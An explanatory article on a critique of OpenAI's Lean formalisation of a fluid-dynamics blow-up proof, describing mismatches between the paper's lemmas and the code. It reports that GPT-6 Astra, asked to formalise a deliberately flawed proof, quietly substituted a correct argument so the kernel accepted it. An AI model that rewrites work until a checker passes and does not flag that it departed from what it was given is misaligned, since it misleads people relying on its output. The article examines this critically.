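OpenAI published that proof as a paper and as Lean code. It shows that a fluid with an outside force acting on it can start out smooth and break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues accept the theorem based on the Lean code. They object that the code does not verify the paper, because in places it proves different lemmas by different arguments.

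Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being nonnegative, though x − 1 is negative when x is below 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the kernel accepted the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

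The cause is similar to the weakness of revising a proof until it passes. The system keeps changing the Lean code until the kernel accepts it, but the kernel doesn't check whether the code follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the code can pass only by departing from it.

One mismatch between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code is in a lemma that inverts a differential operator on functions of two periodic variables. To bound the first m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input F, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The Lean result is therefore weaker, because it requires F to be smoother.

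The paper's version nevertheless looks correct. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave by at most about |k|ᵐ, and inverting the operator adds one more factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. After both steps the terms still shrink like 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions the sum of such terms is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder argument that needs the terms to shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it requires F to have one extra derivative.

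A second mismatch is in an estimate used to show that a solution is unique. The paper bounds a pressure term by one measure of the difference between two solutions. The bound in Lean also involves the gradient of that difference, and its proof uses different inequalities, so one bound can't simply replace the other.

These examples don't show an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI does not appear to have replied. A formalisation can establish a theorem without following the paper, so for readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, small differences in lemmas are harmless if the main statement matches. But OpenAI describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" its paper, and a reader could take that to include the lemmas.

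Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their theorem applies to methods that must be right about every text in an infinite family, including texts whose definitions depend on unsolvable problems. We can infer little from it about how often a careful translator would make mistakes on ordinary papers.

They advise giving the written proof the same peer review as any other, even when Lean has confirmed the theorem. For example, a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another paper can't cite the Lean code for it and has to check the written argument.
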